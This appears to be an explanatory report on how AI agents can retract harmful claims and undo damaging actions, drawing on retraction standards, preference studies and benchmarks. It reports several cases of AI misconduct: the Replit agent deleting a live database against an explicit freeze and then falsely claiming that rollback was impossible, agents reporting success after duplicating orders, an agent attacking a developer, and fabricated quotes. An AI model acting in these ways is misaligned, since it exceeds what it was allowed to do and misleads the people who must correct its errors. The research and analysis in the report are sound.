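The three models are more than a year old, and a chatbot that searches the web can look up a paper's status. But many people still run downloaded models offline. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes another downloadable model, OLMo 3, confidently repeating a claim that had since been corrected in the scientific record. Developers can't recall downloaded copies, and a web search helps only if a notice exists.

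### What a good notice contains

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journal editors on when and how to withdraw papers. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) set out what a notice should do:

- link to the retracted article in every online version, and identify it clearly
- say that it is a retraction, who is retracting the article and why
- appear promptly and be free for everyone to read
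- stick to facts and avoid inflammatory language

Many retraction notices are inadequate. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, as saying that some state only that a paper "has been retracted". When COPE revised its guidelines in 2025, it again told editors to publish notices "as soon as possible", without waiting for uncooperative authors or a university's investigation. Andrew Grey, who has exposed many flawed papers, thinks "as soon as possible" is too vague, because a notice can take many months to appear even after a journal has decided to retract.

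When a case will take time to resolve, journals can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers about a credible problem before the editor has settled it. Operators of agents could do the same within hours. The newsletter could mark the post as disputed as soon as Amsel complained, and retract it once someone had checked the court record.

Correcting the record takes more than marking the original. In its 2024 standard for publishers, *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)*, NISO asks them to put "RETRACTED:" at the front of a withdrawn paper's title. The colon distinguishes the label from a title that happens to begin with the same word, such as "Retracted Teeth". NISO also asks publishers to watermark the file, link the paper and the retraction notice to each other, and notify databases and archives in machine-readable form. It accepts that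 publishers may not always know where the copies are.

### Ars Technica's retraction

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about MJ Rathbun's attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written, including a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output" would become harder to trace. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Benj Edwards, one of the article's two reporters, took responsibility. He said he had been ill and rushing, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog instead of a direct quotation. According to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, Shambaugh pointed out the error, and Ars Technica later dismissed Edwards.

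404 Media reports that the article disappeared that same Friday. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates its removal to Sunday, when an editor's note replaced it. The earlier date seems more likely, because 404 Media's reporter followed the link on Sunday, apparently before the note went up, and found an error page. If so, anyone who returned to the article over the weekend before the note went up learned only that it was gone.

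The note meets most of COPE's requirements. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, signed it. It said that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations, and it apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. It appeared within two days on the site that had published the error.

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the full text of the removed article and give the specific reason for the retraction. Some readers had taken the phrase "this story did not meet our standards" to mean that the story of the agent's attack was unreliable. The removal had therefore cast doubt on a real event and harmed Shambaugh, whom the article had misquoted. The passages of Fisher's note that 404 Media reproduces don't repeat the invented sentences, so a reader who remembered one of them might not have realised it was false.

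Shambaugh still considers the episode an example of accountability working. Ars Technica has a reputation to protect, and its statement drew more than 1,300 comments, so many people saw it. Nobody has published how many of them had read the original article.

### Deleting the text or marking it

Some texts should be removed entirely, though NISO reserves this for rare cases, such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy or to public health. A text that is marked but left up still exposes people to the claim, and Slaughter and colleagues note that reading a false statement can make people more likely to agree with it later, even if they doubted it at first. A late note may even draw more views to a post that was fading. When a note arrived after more than 47 hours, later views were 13.6% higher than the researchers estimated they would have been without it.

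Silent deletion removes the evidence and leaves copies with nothing to link back to. When NISO launched its standard, it warned that researchers are more likely to keep citing work that a publisher withdraws "silently". Deletion can also remove a correction, because a note can't appear once its post is gone. Chuai and colleagues found that users deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note, compared with 9.8% of posts without one.

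NISO's procedure for removals is a sensible compromise because it removes the body of the text but keeps the title, the authors' names and the retraction notice. When the text accuses a private person, the headline should go too if it states the accusation. The newsletter could keep the page at its old address, remove the accusation, and explain that its agent confused two people with similar names and that the court record concerns someone else. Amsel should decide whether the notice names her, and she should get a copy of the original post, which she may need for a defamation claim. The newsletter should then send the notice to the subscribers who received the accusation and to the two websites and the forum that copied it, preferably the same day.

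## What makes a repair good, and can agents be steered towards one?

An agent that has falsely accused Ruth Amsel could delete the post within a minute, or it could spend the afternoon checking its other posts for confused names and writing to every site that copied the accusation. To build an agent that picks the better repair, developers first need to know what people think a better repair is. Li and colleagues, who call this problem harm recovery, asked about 250 people to compare repair plans, used the answers to choose between plans that an agent had written, and tested whether the repairs improved.

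### Repair as an optimisation problem

Let *S* be the set of all states a computer can be in, and *A* the set of small actions the agent can take, such as a click or a keystroke. A function *T* gives the state that results from an action. Recovery begins in a harmful state, *s*ₕ, and the agent's actions trace a path τ through other states. The path must end in *S*_safe, the set of states in which the agent has repaired as much of the harm as it can.

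Many paths may end safely, so a reward function *R* gives each path a score for how well people would judge it. The best policy (a rule for choosing actions) is the one with the highest expected score:

π* = arg max over π of E[*R*(τ)], subject to *s*_end ∈ *S*_safe

In the paper's example, an agent installs an update from a vendor's server that attackers have taken over, and its computer joins a network of hijacked machines. The agent could disconnect the computer and stop the malicious program, or it could wipe the disk, reinstall everything and change every password. Both paths end in a safe state, and *R* has to reflect which one people prefer.

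This definition suits a hijacked computer better than it suits Amsel's case. A state covers the screen, files and running programs that an agent can observe on the machine. It doesn't cover what newsletter readers believe or whether a client has left, so the system could count as safe while Amsel is still losing work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes a similar point about undo functions, noting that reverting a local file does not retract a release and cancelling an operation does not remove data someone has already copied. The formula also treats the agent as the only thing that changes the state, but forum users can copy an accusation while the agent is still planning.

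### What the assumed harm detector leaves out

Li and colleagues assume a perfect detector that labels every state as harmful or safe, so that they can study recovery separately from detection. This is reasonable, but several real repairs failed at detection. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to find its model's false murder tip. A detector also has to detect when a harm is over, or the agent will stop repairing too early or continue when repair is no longer needed.

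Agents often miss harm when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* describes 300 tasks with innocent instructions, where the harm comes from the context or the outcome. Such attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against some agents.

But a perfect detector would not be enough either. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 mistakes that agents had made while doing simulated tasks, such as changing settings on a customer's phone line. They restored the moment just after each mistake and let other models continue from there. Across 12 models, the share of runs that corrected the mistake was:

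- 2% with no help
- 2% when the model learned that one of its earlier actions was an error
- 2% when it learned which action
- 11% when it also received a description of the error and guidance on repairing it

Some of these mistakes could not be fixed, so no model could have corrected them all. Still, telling most models about the error achieved almost nothing, but giving them a plan helped. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which corrected 21% of errors without help and 43% with a plan. These results support Li and colleagues' decision to focus on plans.

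### What people prefer in a repair plan

Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write 775 scenarios in which an agent had harmed someone's finances, reputation, mental health or other interests. They instructed the model to write situations with several reasonable remedies and no obvious best one, and gave it examples they had written themselves. In one example, an agent retrains a hiring system to overlook fewer candidates from underrepresented groups, and the system begins to give strong applicants low scores. A language model then wrote competing repair plans.

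In the first round, 20 people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. The researchers derived a rubric of eight qualities from 40 of these comparisons. In the second round, 230 people rated pairs of plans on each quality from 1 to 5 and chose the plan they would want the agent to carry out. This produced 1,130 paired judgments.

A logistic regression then estimated how much each quality affected the choice. The table gives its coefficients, and the last column converts them into odds multipliers. A multiplier of 1.29 means one extra point on a quality raises the odds of choosing a plan by 29%, if the two plans score the same on everything else.

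| Quality | What raters judged | Coefficient | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | How quickly the agent could carry out the whole plan | +0.258 | 1.29 |
| Focus | Whether it targets the core problem without overreach | +0.249 | 1.28 |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether it deals with every harm and every part of the problem | −0.319 | 0.73 |
| Side harms | Whether it avoids causing new harm | +0.089 | 1.09 |
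| Communication | How well it informs users and others affected | +0.086 | 1.09 |
| Autonomy | Whether it respects users' choices and consults them | +0.054 | 1.06 |
| Likelihood of success | Whether it would work as intended | −0.023 | 0.98 |
| Long-term resolution | Whether it prevents a repeat | −0.082 | 0.92 |

Only speed, focus and comprehensiveness had statistically significant effects, and raters preferred less comprehensive plans. Suppose they give the quick deletion of Amsel's post 5 for speed, 5 for focus and 2 for comprehensiveness, and the afternoon's work 2, 3 and 5. If the plans tie on the other qualities, the difference in favour of deletion is 3 × 0.258 + 2 × 0.249 + 3 × 0.319 = 2.229. That gives odds of about 9 to 1, so roughly 90% of raters would choose deletion.

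I would not read this as a dislike of thoroughness as such, and the regression doesn't require that reading.

The comparison holds the other ratings fixed, including those for success and for preventing a repeat, so a plan that covers more without being more likely to work may simply have more steps. The effect for side harms wasn't significant, but its margin of error runs from about −0.10 to 0.28, so avoiding new harm could matter as much as speed.

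The preferences also varied with the situation. An algorithm grouped the scenarios' vocabulary into ten topics, and the researchers estimated how each topic changed the importance of each quality:

importance of a quality = β + γ₁*t*₁ + … + γ₁₀*t*₁₀

Here β is the quality's general weight, each *t* is a topic's share of the scenario, and each γ is the amount that the topic adds. Because the shares sum to one, β is hard to separate from the γs, so comparisons between topics are more informative than any single value. Focus gained 0.40 in scenarios about cloud energy and 0.12 in scenarios about community platforms. Autonomy gained most in mental health support (0.26), and speed gained most in city traffic routing (0.24). Communication gained 0.31 where agents controlled people's access to systems but lost 0.12 on social media. The social media result is puzzling for public harms, because correcting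 them involves communication. Perhaps raters cared more about getting a bad post taken down quickly than about the explanation.

### How much the raters agreed

Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.15. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that chance would produce, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If raters choose between two plans and pick each equally often, the agreement expected by chance (*p*ₑ) is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.15 means that the observed agreement (*p*ₒ) is 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.575. Two raters would choose the same plan in 57 or 58 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. With only 130 pairs, the true kappa could plausibly be close to zero or above 0.3.

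Li and colleagues consider the low agreement itself a finding, since people weigh speed, thoroughness and autonomy differently. The raters' written explanations partly support this. One rater in the first round wanted the immediate harm handled first and dismissed the alternative as "mostly paperwork". Another, in a scenario with millions of dollars at stake, preferred a plan for restitution because the other plan only stopped the harm in progress. But hasty ratings, or plans of nearly equal quality, would also produce a low kappa. Having some people judge the same pair twice would have helped distinguish these causes.

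Low agreement between raters limits what a model can learn from their ratings. If two raters agree 57.5% of the time, even a perfect model of average opinion could correctly predict one person's choice at most about 69% of the time. An agent that follows average opinion will often choose a repair that the person it is addressing would have rejected.

### Choosing the best of ten plans

Learning *R* directly would require people to judge complete recoveries, action by action, which is too expensive to do at scale. Li and colleagues had people judge written plans and built a simpler procedure around them:

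1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a description of the harm and of the computer's current state, and writes ten repair plans in ordinary language.
2. A reward model scores each plan.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out the plan with the highest score, and may depart from it if a step fails.

The reward model is a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model with about 600 million parameters. The researchers trained it on the paired judgments to score the preferred plan higher than the rejected one. Training took 20 to 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

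Another test used no trained reward model. Instead, GPT-4.1 read the eight-quality rubric, compared the plans two at a time and selected the one with the most wins. It was given the qualities but had to estimate how much people care about each.

Neither version changes Claude's own parameters, so Claude hasn't learned to repair harm better. Whether developers can train it to do so is a separate question. The method can only select from the plans Claude proposes, so if none of the ten involves telling Amsel about the mistake, the reward model can't add that step.

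A high score also doesn't mean that a plan will work. *AndroidFlux* (2026) describes a test for reward models that ranks recovery actions by their results. Twelve agents continue from the state that each action leads to, and the test ranks an action higher if more of them succeed. This approach is good at finding repairs that work, but it needs a clear definition of success. A reward model trained on people's opinions can take account of things like consultation, which are harder to check automatically.

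### The BackBench results

To test the method, Li and colleagues built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. The tasks cover lost access to systems, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security breaches. Each of about 25 starting situations appears twice, once with a limit of 15 actions and once with a limit of 50.

In one task, an agent has shared a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company's general chat channel instead of the accountants' private one. In the paper's illustration, the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team has access, shares the file in the right channel and explains the mistake.

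Thirty people watched pairs of videos of agents attempting these repairs and chose the better attempt. Their choices were converted into ratings like those of chess players, in which a lead of *D* points corresponds to odds of 10^(*D*/400). The agent with the reward model finished 120 points above the base agent, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 without either selection method. That lead corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1, meaning people would prefer its repair 67% of the time. The rubric version led the base agent by 75 points, a preference of 61%. Both gains were statistically significant and were largest when the agent had only 15 actions.

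The researchers also had GPT-4.1 judge written summaries of the repairs:

| Comparison | Preferred by people | Preferred by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model over base agent | 67% | 67% |
| Rubric over base agent | 61% | 75% |
| Reward model over rubric | 57% | 40% |

Both methods beat the base agent in human and GPT-4.1 evaluations, but the evaluations differ on which method is better, and the gap between the methods is within the margin of error. Training a reward model on more than a thousand human judgments may therefore have been little better than giving a language model the rubric.

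More seriously, the base agent started work without a written plan. The other two agents had a plan and had also selected it from ten candidates, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of planning from that of choosing well. Running a randomly chosen plan from the ten would have separated them. Dokme and colleagues' results suggest that having a plan could account for much of the gain, although their guidance contained facts about the error that Claude had to work out for itself in this experiment.

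Raters were also instructed to choose the faster of two agents that achieved the same outcome. One rater compared two agents that had each sent a message telling people to disregard an earlier one, but not what to do next. The rater chose the agent that finished at 13 seconds over the one that finished at 19. This rule probably helped the reward model, which had learned from people who preferred fast plans.

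A preference of 67% shows only that one repair looked better than another, and both may have been poor. Dokme and colleagues measured success more directly, counting a recovery as complete only if the agent corrected the error, damaged nothing it had to protect and finished the original task. In the customer-service tasks, it also had to tell the user about the error. GPT-6.1-sol, a much newer model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, recovered completely in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a plan. None of the other 11 models did better than 12%, even with a plan.

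Reports from ordinary use are also discouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined 128 public accounts of people using recovery tools in agent software, and found that 45 of the recoveries failed and 54 were only partial. In one case, a "revert" function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. People are more likely to post about a failure than a success, so recoveries probably succeed more often than these accounts suggest.

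### Would an injured person choose the fast, narrow repair?

Li and colleagues' raters were people in the United States who had university degrees and could program, not victims of the harm. In the first round, they were told to imagine that the harm had happened to them. In the second, they were asked which plan they would want "if you were in this situation where harm was caused". A programmer could easily answer that as the person whose system had gone wrong and who wants it working again, rather than as the person harmed.

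Most of the BackBench tasks also concern damage that an agent can repair from one computer. In one exception that a rater described, an agent deleted a false tweet, posted a correction and promised to review future posts. But the planning instructions told Claude that it could not email the user or anyone else affected. If an agent had accused Amsel by email, this rule would have stopped it from emailing a correction to the recipients.

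Studies of people who have actually suffered harm have found different preferences, though none of them concerns AI agents. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of a representative sample of Americans about companies that lose customers' data. Asked what would highly satisfy them, 68% chose measures to prevent another breach, 64% chose free credit monitoring or a similar service, and 63% chose immediate notification. Fewer chose compensation for the inconvenience. The notification result supports speed, but the most popular measure, prevention, had no significant effect on the choices of Li and colleagues' raters.

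Patients harmed by medical errors also want more than a quick fix. *Recognition of medical error* lists five things they want from their doctors: a statement that an error occurred, a description of it, the reason it happened, the steps that will prevent a repeat, and an apology. *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, a review of earlier studies, found that patients and their families wanted evidence that the people involved had learned from the error and that the institution had changed.

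Amsel's position is closest to that of someone suing for libel. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of Iowa studied almost every American libel case from 1974 to 1984 and interviewed many of the people involved. Bezanson et al. reported that money was often not the parties' main motive. According to a Poynter article (2022) by the founder of a company that sells software for handling corrections, plaintiffs mainly wanted to restore their reputations, correct falsehoods or get revenge. While 83% of plaintiffs were interested in alternatives to a lawsuit, most wanted one only if it offered public vindication. Many had contacted the news outlet first and met with indifference or arrogance. People angry enough to sue may want more than a typical victim does. Even so, silently deleting the post would be fast and narrow but would provide almost nothing these plaintiffs asked for.

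Online abuse is a less exact comparison, because the abuser usually means to do harm. In *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025), 78 of 116 people who had experienced abuse wanted platforms to suspend the abuser, 51 to remove the content and 45 to label it. The most popular response was again the one that would prevent further harm.

The rubric leaves out some of what injured people want. It has no separate quality for compensation, for accepting responsibility or for an apology. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. The disputes were often long, and their outcomes included restitution for individuals, changes to the system and changes in policy. An agent can't deliver most of this in 15 actions, and it would be unfair to mark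 it down for that. But an operator could mistake a high score on the rubric for a sign that nothing more is due. Organisations already tend to stop before providing a remedy. Of the 1,060 incidents that Xiao and colleagues examined, 54% led to some acknowledgment of the harm and only 15% to any remedy.

Speed matters a great deal for a false accusation, because every hour brings more readers. Amsel would probably want the post withdrawn at once, with a notice saying it was false, and the slower work done the same day. Li and colleagues asked raters to choose one plan or the other, so we can't tell how many would have preferred a quick repair followed by a thorough one. A future study could let people put several repairs in order and recruit people actually harmed by an agent's mistake.

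## Why do agents' attempts to undo damage cause further harm?

A fast repair can make things worse if the agent starts it without knowing which of its earlier actions took effect. Agents often bundle several actions into one block of code. If the block fails halfway, the earlier actions have already taken effect, but the agent may see only an error message. Engineers call this partial execution. The agent then tends to fix the code and run the whole block again, including the actions that already took effect.

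### How one order becomes two

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle and have it delivered to a new address. The agent writes a block with four steps:

1. Add the kettle to the cart.
2. Save the new address.
3. Place the order and pay.
4. Display the order number.

The shop stores the order number under the name "order_id", but the agent's code looks for "order_number", so the fourth step fails. By then the shop has taken the payment. The agent reads the error, corrects the name and runs all four steps again. They all work this time, and the agent reports success. Two kettles are on their way, the user has paid twice, and the account holds two copies of the address.

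The agent could have avoided this by checking the list of orders before trying again. If it notices the second order later, it has to cancel exactly one of the two, and it may cancel both or remove something the user had put in the cart earlier.

### How often recovery does harm

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) looked for harmful recovery attempts in recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which agents complete tasks by writing code. Most other studies of recovery plant the faults, but these failures came from the agents' own code. In 13,988 runs, the researchers found 1,897 blocks of code that failed after issuing at least one command to change data. After 70.6% of these failures, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same commands again.

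From a slightly larger list of 1,917 cases, they drew 100 from models released before 2025 and 100 from models released in 2025 and 2026. They replayed all 200 and saved the apps' databases at three points: before the failed block, just after it, and at the end of the run. They compared the first two copies to see whether the failed block had changed anything, and the last two to see what the agent did next. They counted the agent's later actions as harmful if they made a change the task didn't allow.

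The databases confirmed partial execution in 145 cases, and the outcome was clear in 143. The agent's recovery was harmful in 30 of these, or 21%. Older models make up most of the full list, though, and their recoveries were harmful more often (18 of 61 cases, against 12 of 82). Weighting the two groups by their true sizes gives a higher estimate:

(1,403 × 0.18 + 514 × 0.12) / (1,403 × 0.61 + 514 × 0.82) = 24.6%

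The 95% interval is 15.6% to 34.4%. There were three kinds of harm. Duplication repeats an effect, as with the second kettle. Destruction removes something that already existed and was unrelated to the task. A wrong change is a new action that nobody asked for, such as ordering the wrong product.

| Model | Harmful recoveries, out of confirmed cases | Duplication | Destruction | Wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
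| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 77 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 24 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 22 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 2 of 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 30 of 143 | 20 | 4 | 6 |

Across the whole sample, including cases where the databases couldn't confirm partial execution, 51 recoveries contained a harmful action, and the agents left the damage unrepaired at the end of the run in 49 of them. The researchers also tested a monitor that looks for repeated commands. It caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm, because some harmful actions, such as a first-time deletion, don't repeat an earlier command.

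These figures are weak evidence about current models. The small model gpt-oss-20b accounted for more than half of the confirmed cases, and most of the rest came from models released before 2025. Only 9 of the 200 sampled cases involved models from 2026. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app. Some of the wrong changes may also have been planning mistakes that the agent would have made without any failure.

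Newer models are much more careful when they can check what happened. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models by making simulated services fail in twelve ways. When a service had carried out a request but its reply was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first.

Agents repeated a request in 56% of runs when the first one was merely delayed. The agent checked, found nothing and tried again, and then the original request arrived as well. Li proves that checking alone can't rule this out unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) cites rates from Li's delayed-request test of 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs with a duplicate, so an operator who reads only the final report will usually miss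 the problem.

### Giving each action an identifier

One remedy is to attach a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to each action. If the shop receives a second order with the same key, it returns the result of the first order and doesn't charge again.

Keys work well when the service accepts them and the agent uses the same key each time it attempts an action. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action could carry a key, agents used keys in 98% of runs and the duplication rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case of duplication, the agent had either omitted the key from its first attempt or changed it on the second.

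Attaching a key does nothing on the many services that don't accept keys. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 12 tasks in which the confirmation of a completed action went missing. Agents using keys recovered every time on the three tasks whose services recognised keys. On five tasks whose services had no protection at all, repeating the action created a duplicate every time.

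Agents can also fail to recognise that two actions are the same. In a pilot with 17 of the AppWorld cases, Trofimov and Novikov had gpt-oss-20b assign identifiers to its own actions. The model did harm in 5 cases with this scheme and 6 without it. When the software flagged an action as already done, the model gave it a new identifier and repeated it. Stronger models do better, but the wording of a prompt can still mislead some of them. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt also listed an invalid "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called the same invalid key a "candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the correct key every time.

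Software could instead build the identifier from the content of the action, so that two identical orders count as one. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. It would also have treated actions that the task required as duplicates in 30 cases, because people sometimes need to add the same product to a cart twice. Identifiers only detect repeated actions, so they can't stop an agent from ordering the wrong product the first time.

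### Holding effects back

A second remedy is to delay the effects until the whole block has succeeded. The agent works on a private copy of the files, and its emails wait in an outbox. If something fails, the software discards the copy and the emails, so there is nothing to undo.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. The system also checks how the steps fit together before releasing anything, so it can detect, for example, when an agent has read a password from a log file and is about to send it to a chat channel. The researchers wrote 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent caused the damage in all 45, defences modelled on existing products prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. Cordon would probably do less well in ordinary use, since the researchers designed both the tasks and the system.

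Cordon also passed all 15 trials of recovery from a failed step, and left no stray changes. Two standard commands in Git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their files, failed every trial and left a median of 73 differences, because they restore only files that Git tracks and the failed agent had created others. An operator who relies on Git to undo an agent's work could easily overlook these untracked files.

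*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats actions differently according to whether they can be undone. It books a hotel immediately, because it can cancel the booking later, but holds a confirmation email until the whole task is ready. In simulated customer-service tasks where 30% of actions failed, agents using the system finished 57% of tasks without leaving unwanted effects behind. Most alternatives achieved 0–7%, though one reached 53% by returning the agent to a saved point and replaying its steps.

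The two methods came apart on emails. The researchers set up 500 runs in which an email was due to go out but the task then fell through:

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Returning to a saved point | 200 |
| Undoing each step afterwards | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Two other methods also sent none, but only after the researchers wrote extra email-specific code. The last row matters most for anyone who wants to use such a system, because a person has to label each tool correctly, and one mistake removes most of the protection. Holding emails back also can't guarantee that two of them go out together. If the first is sent and the second fails, the result is another partial execution.

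### Compensating actions

A third remedy is the compensating action, such as a refund after a charge. The idea comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed breaking a long operation into smaller ones, each with its own compensating action, and called the result a saga. If an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel first and then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

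*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the job of undoing an agent's actions to separate software. The software logs every action. When one fails, it tries again or looks for an alternative, and if that doesn't work, it undoes the earlier actions in reverse order. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent should have cancelled the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while ordinary agents never did. With the stronger GPT-5.4, neither RAC nor any other method succeeded in any of three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but they show that even this simple clean-up was unreliable.

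Compensation can go wrong in several ways. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of an agent that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, exceeding its €1,500 budget. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. They also describe an agent that refunds a payment without knowing whether it went through. If the payment failed, the refund gives away money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a compensating action can fail like any other action.

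The software also has to identify which action undoes another. When RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no lasting effects. It could therefore treat an email tool with no "unsend" command as harmless, and might report a complete clean-up even though the recipient still has the message. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification that needs more work. It would be safer to assume that the effects are lasting and warn the operator.

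Tool makers could explain how to reverse an action or find out whether it happened, but the usual format has no field for either. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that use this format, the Model Context Protocol, which is a common standard for connecting agents to services. It lets a tool's maker say, among other things, whether the tool is destructive or safe to repeat.

### When the record is wrong

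All these repairs depend on an accurate account of what the agent has done. Tidying that account after a mistake, so that the error doesn't confuse the agent or whichever model takes over, can cause further harm if the error's effects remain in the world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this by freezing agents partway through a task, editing their history and letting GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

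In the first experiment, an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. When the researchers added a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, the next model got 66% of the following entries right, compared with 51% after a neutral note of the same length. When they rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the right value from the start, the model got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history. The rewritten history also contained the right answer, but it gave the model no reason to go back and fix the entry.

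Much of the note's benefit came from the answer it contained. In a follow-up, a message that identified the error without giving the right value had no clear effect. This fits Dokme and colleagues' results with and without repair guidance.

In the second experiment, which used AppWorld, the researchers froze an agent just after it had changed a database. They then varied whether the change was actually present in the database and whether the history recorded it as successful. The table shows how often the next model completed the task.

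| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |

Models did better in both cases when the history was true. A false report of failure also led to duplicates. In tasks where the change had added a new entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the history correctly recorded success. The false report included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may have made it unusually persuasive. Still, an operator who wipes an agent's history after an accident probably makes another accident more likely.

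### The Replit database

An agent can also misinform its user about what can be repaired. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The loss fell on the agent's own user, so it was not a public harm in the sense used here.

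The agent admitted that it had broken its instructions and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". In posts from 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The agent could perhaps have known that a rollback would work, since The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that says it covers "any database changes". Lemkin couldn't tell whether the agent had made up its answer or didn't know about the feature.

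If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost data that was recoverable. The agent's frank confession may have made its false claim more convincing, because people don't expect someone who admits to a disaster to be wrong about how bad it is. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is probably the most valuable change because it doesn't depend on the agent understanding or obeying instructions.

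### Posts and messages to strangers

Engineers developed these remedies mainly for bookings, payments and files. They work less well when an agent has told a newsletter's readers that Ruth Amsel defrauded her clients.

Holding effects back carries over best to messages, because a post or an email can wait in an outbox as easily as a payment can. But the software releases the message once the task has succeeded, and the agent regarded the accusation as a success. Neither Cordon nor Atomix checks whether a statement is true. Atomix does let the operator add a check before release, which the newsletter could use to compare the name and address in the court record with Amsel's. Holding back is impossible when the agent needs a reply before it can continue, as when it asks a court clerk a question.

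Compensating actions work poorly for public messages. The agent can delete a post, but Trofimov and Novikov point out that other people may already have acted on it. In their example, an agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has started to act on it. Amsel's client is in the same position as that supplier, and the agent may not know that the client has left. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only real protection in such cases is to control who sees a message before it goes out.

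Identifiers could prevent mistakes in sending a correction, although they can't withdraw the accusation. Suppose the agent starts emailing a correction to 20,000 subscribers and its program crashes after 8,000. If it starts again from the beginning, 8,000 people receive a second email about Amsel and fraud. If it assumes that it finished, 12,000 people never learn that the accusation was false. A separate identifier for each recipient would let the agent resume safely, provided that the email service accepted such identifiers.

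Services often don't accept keys. Li modelled the simulated services on common industry practice, and only one of the social networks accepted keys, while the email service didn't. Another network offered no way to list past posts, so an agent that got no reply couldn't find out whether its post had appeared. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends software that checks what happened before it repeats an action, but on that network the software would have no list of posts to check.

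An accurate record is useful whatever the service allows. The newsletter's own software should log every address that received the accusation and every address that received the correction, and keep both lists where the agent can't edit them. After a crash, the agent could email only the addresses on the first list that aren't on the second. A crash between sending an email and logging it could still produce one duplicate, which is a much smaller problem than 8,000 duplicates.

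## Can agents be trained to disclose and repair harm?

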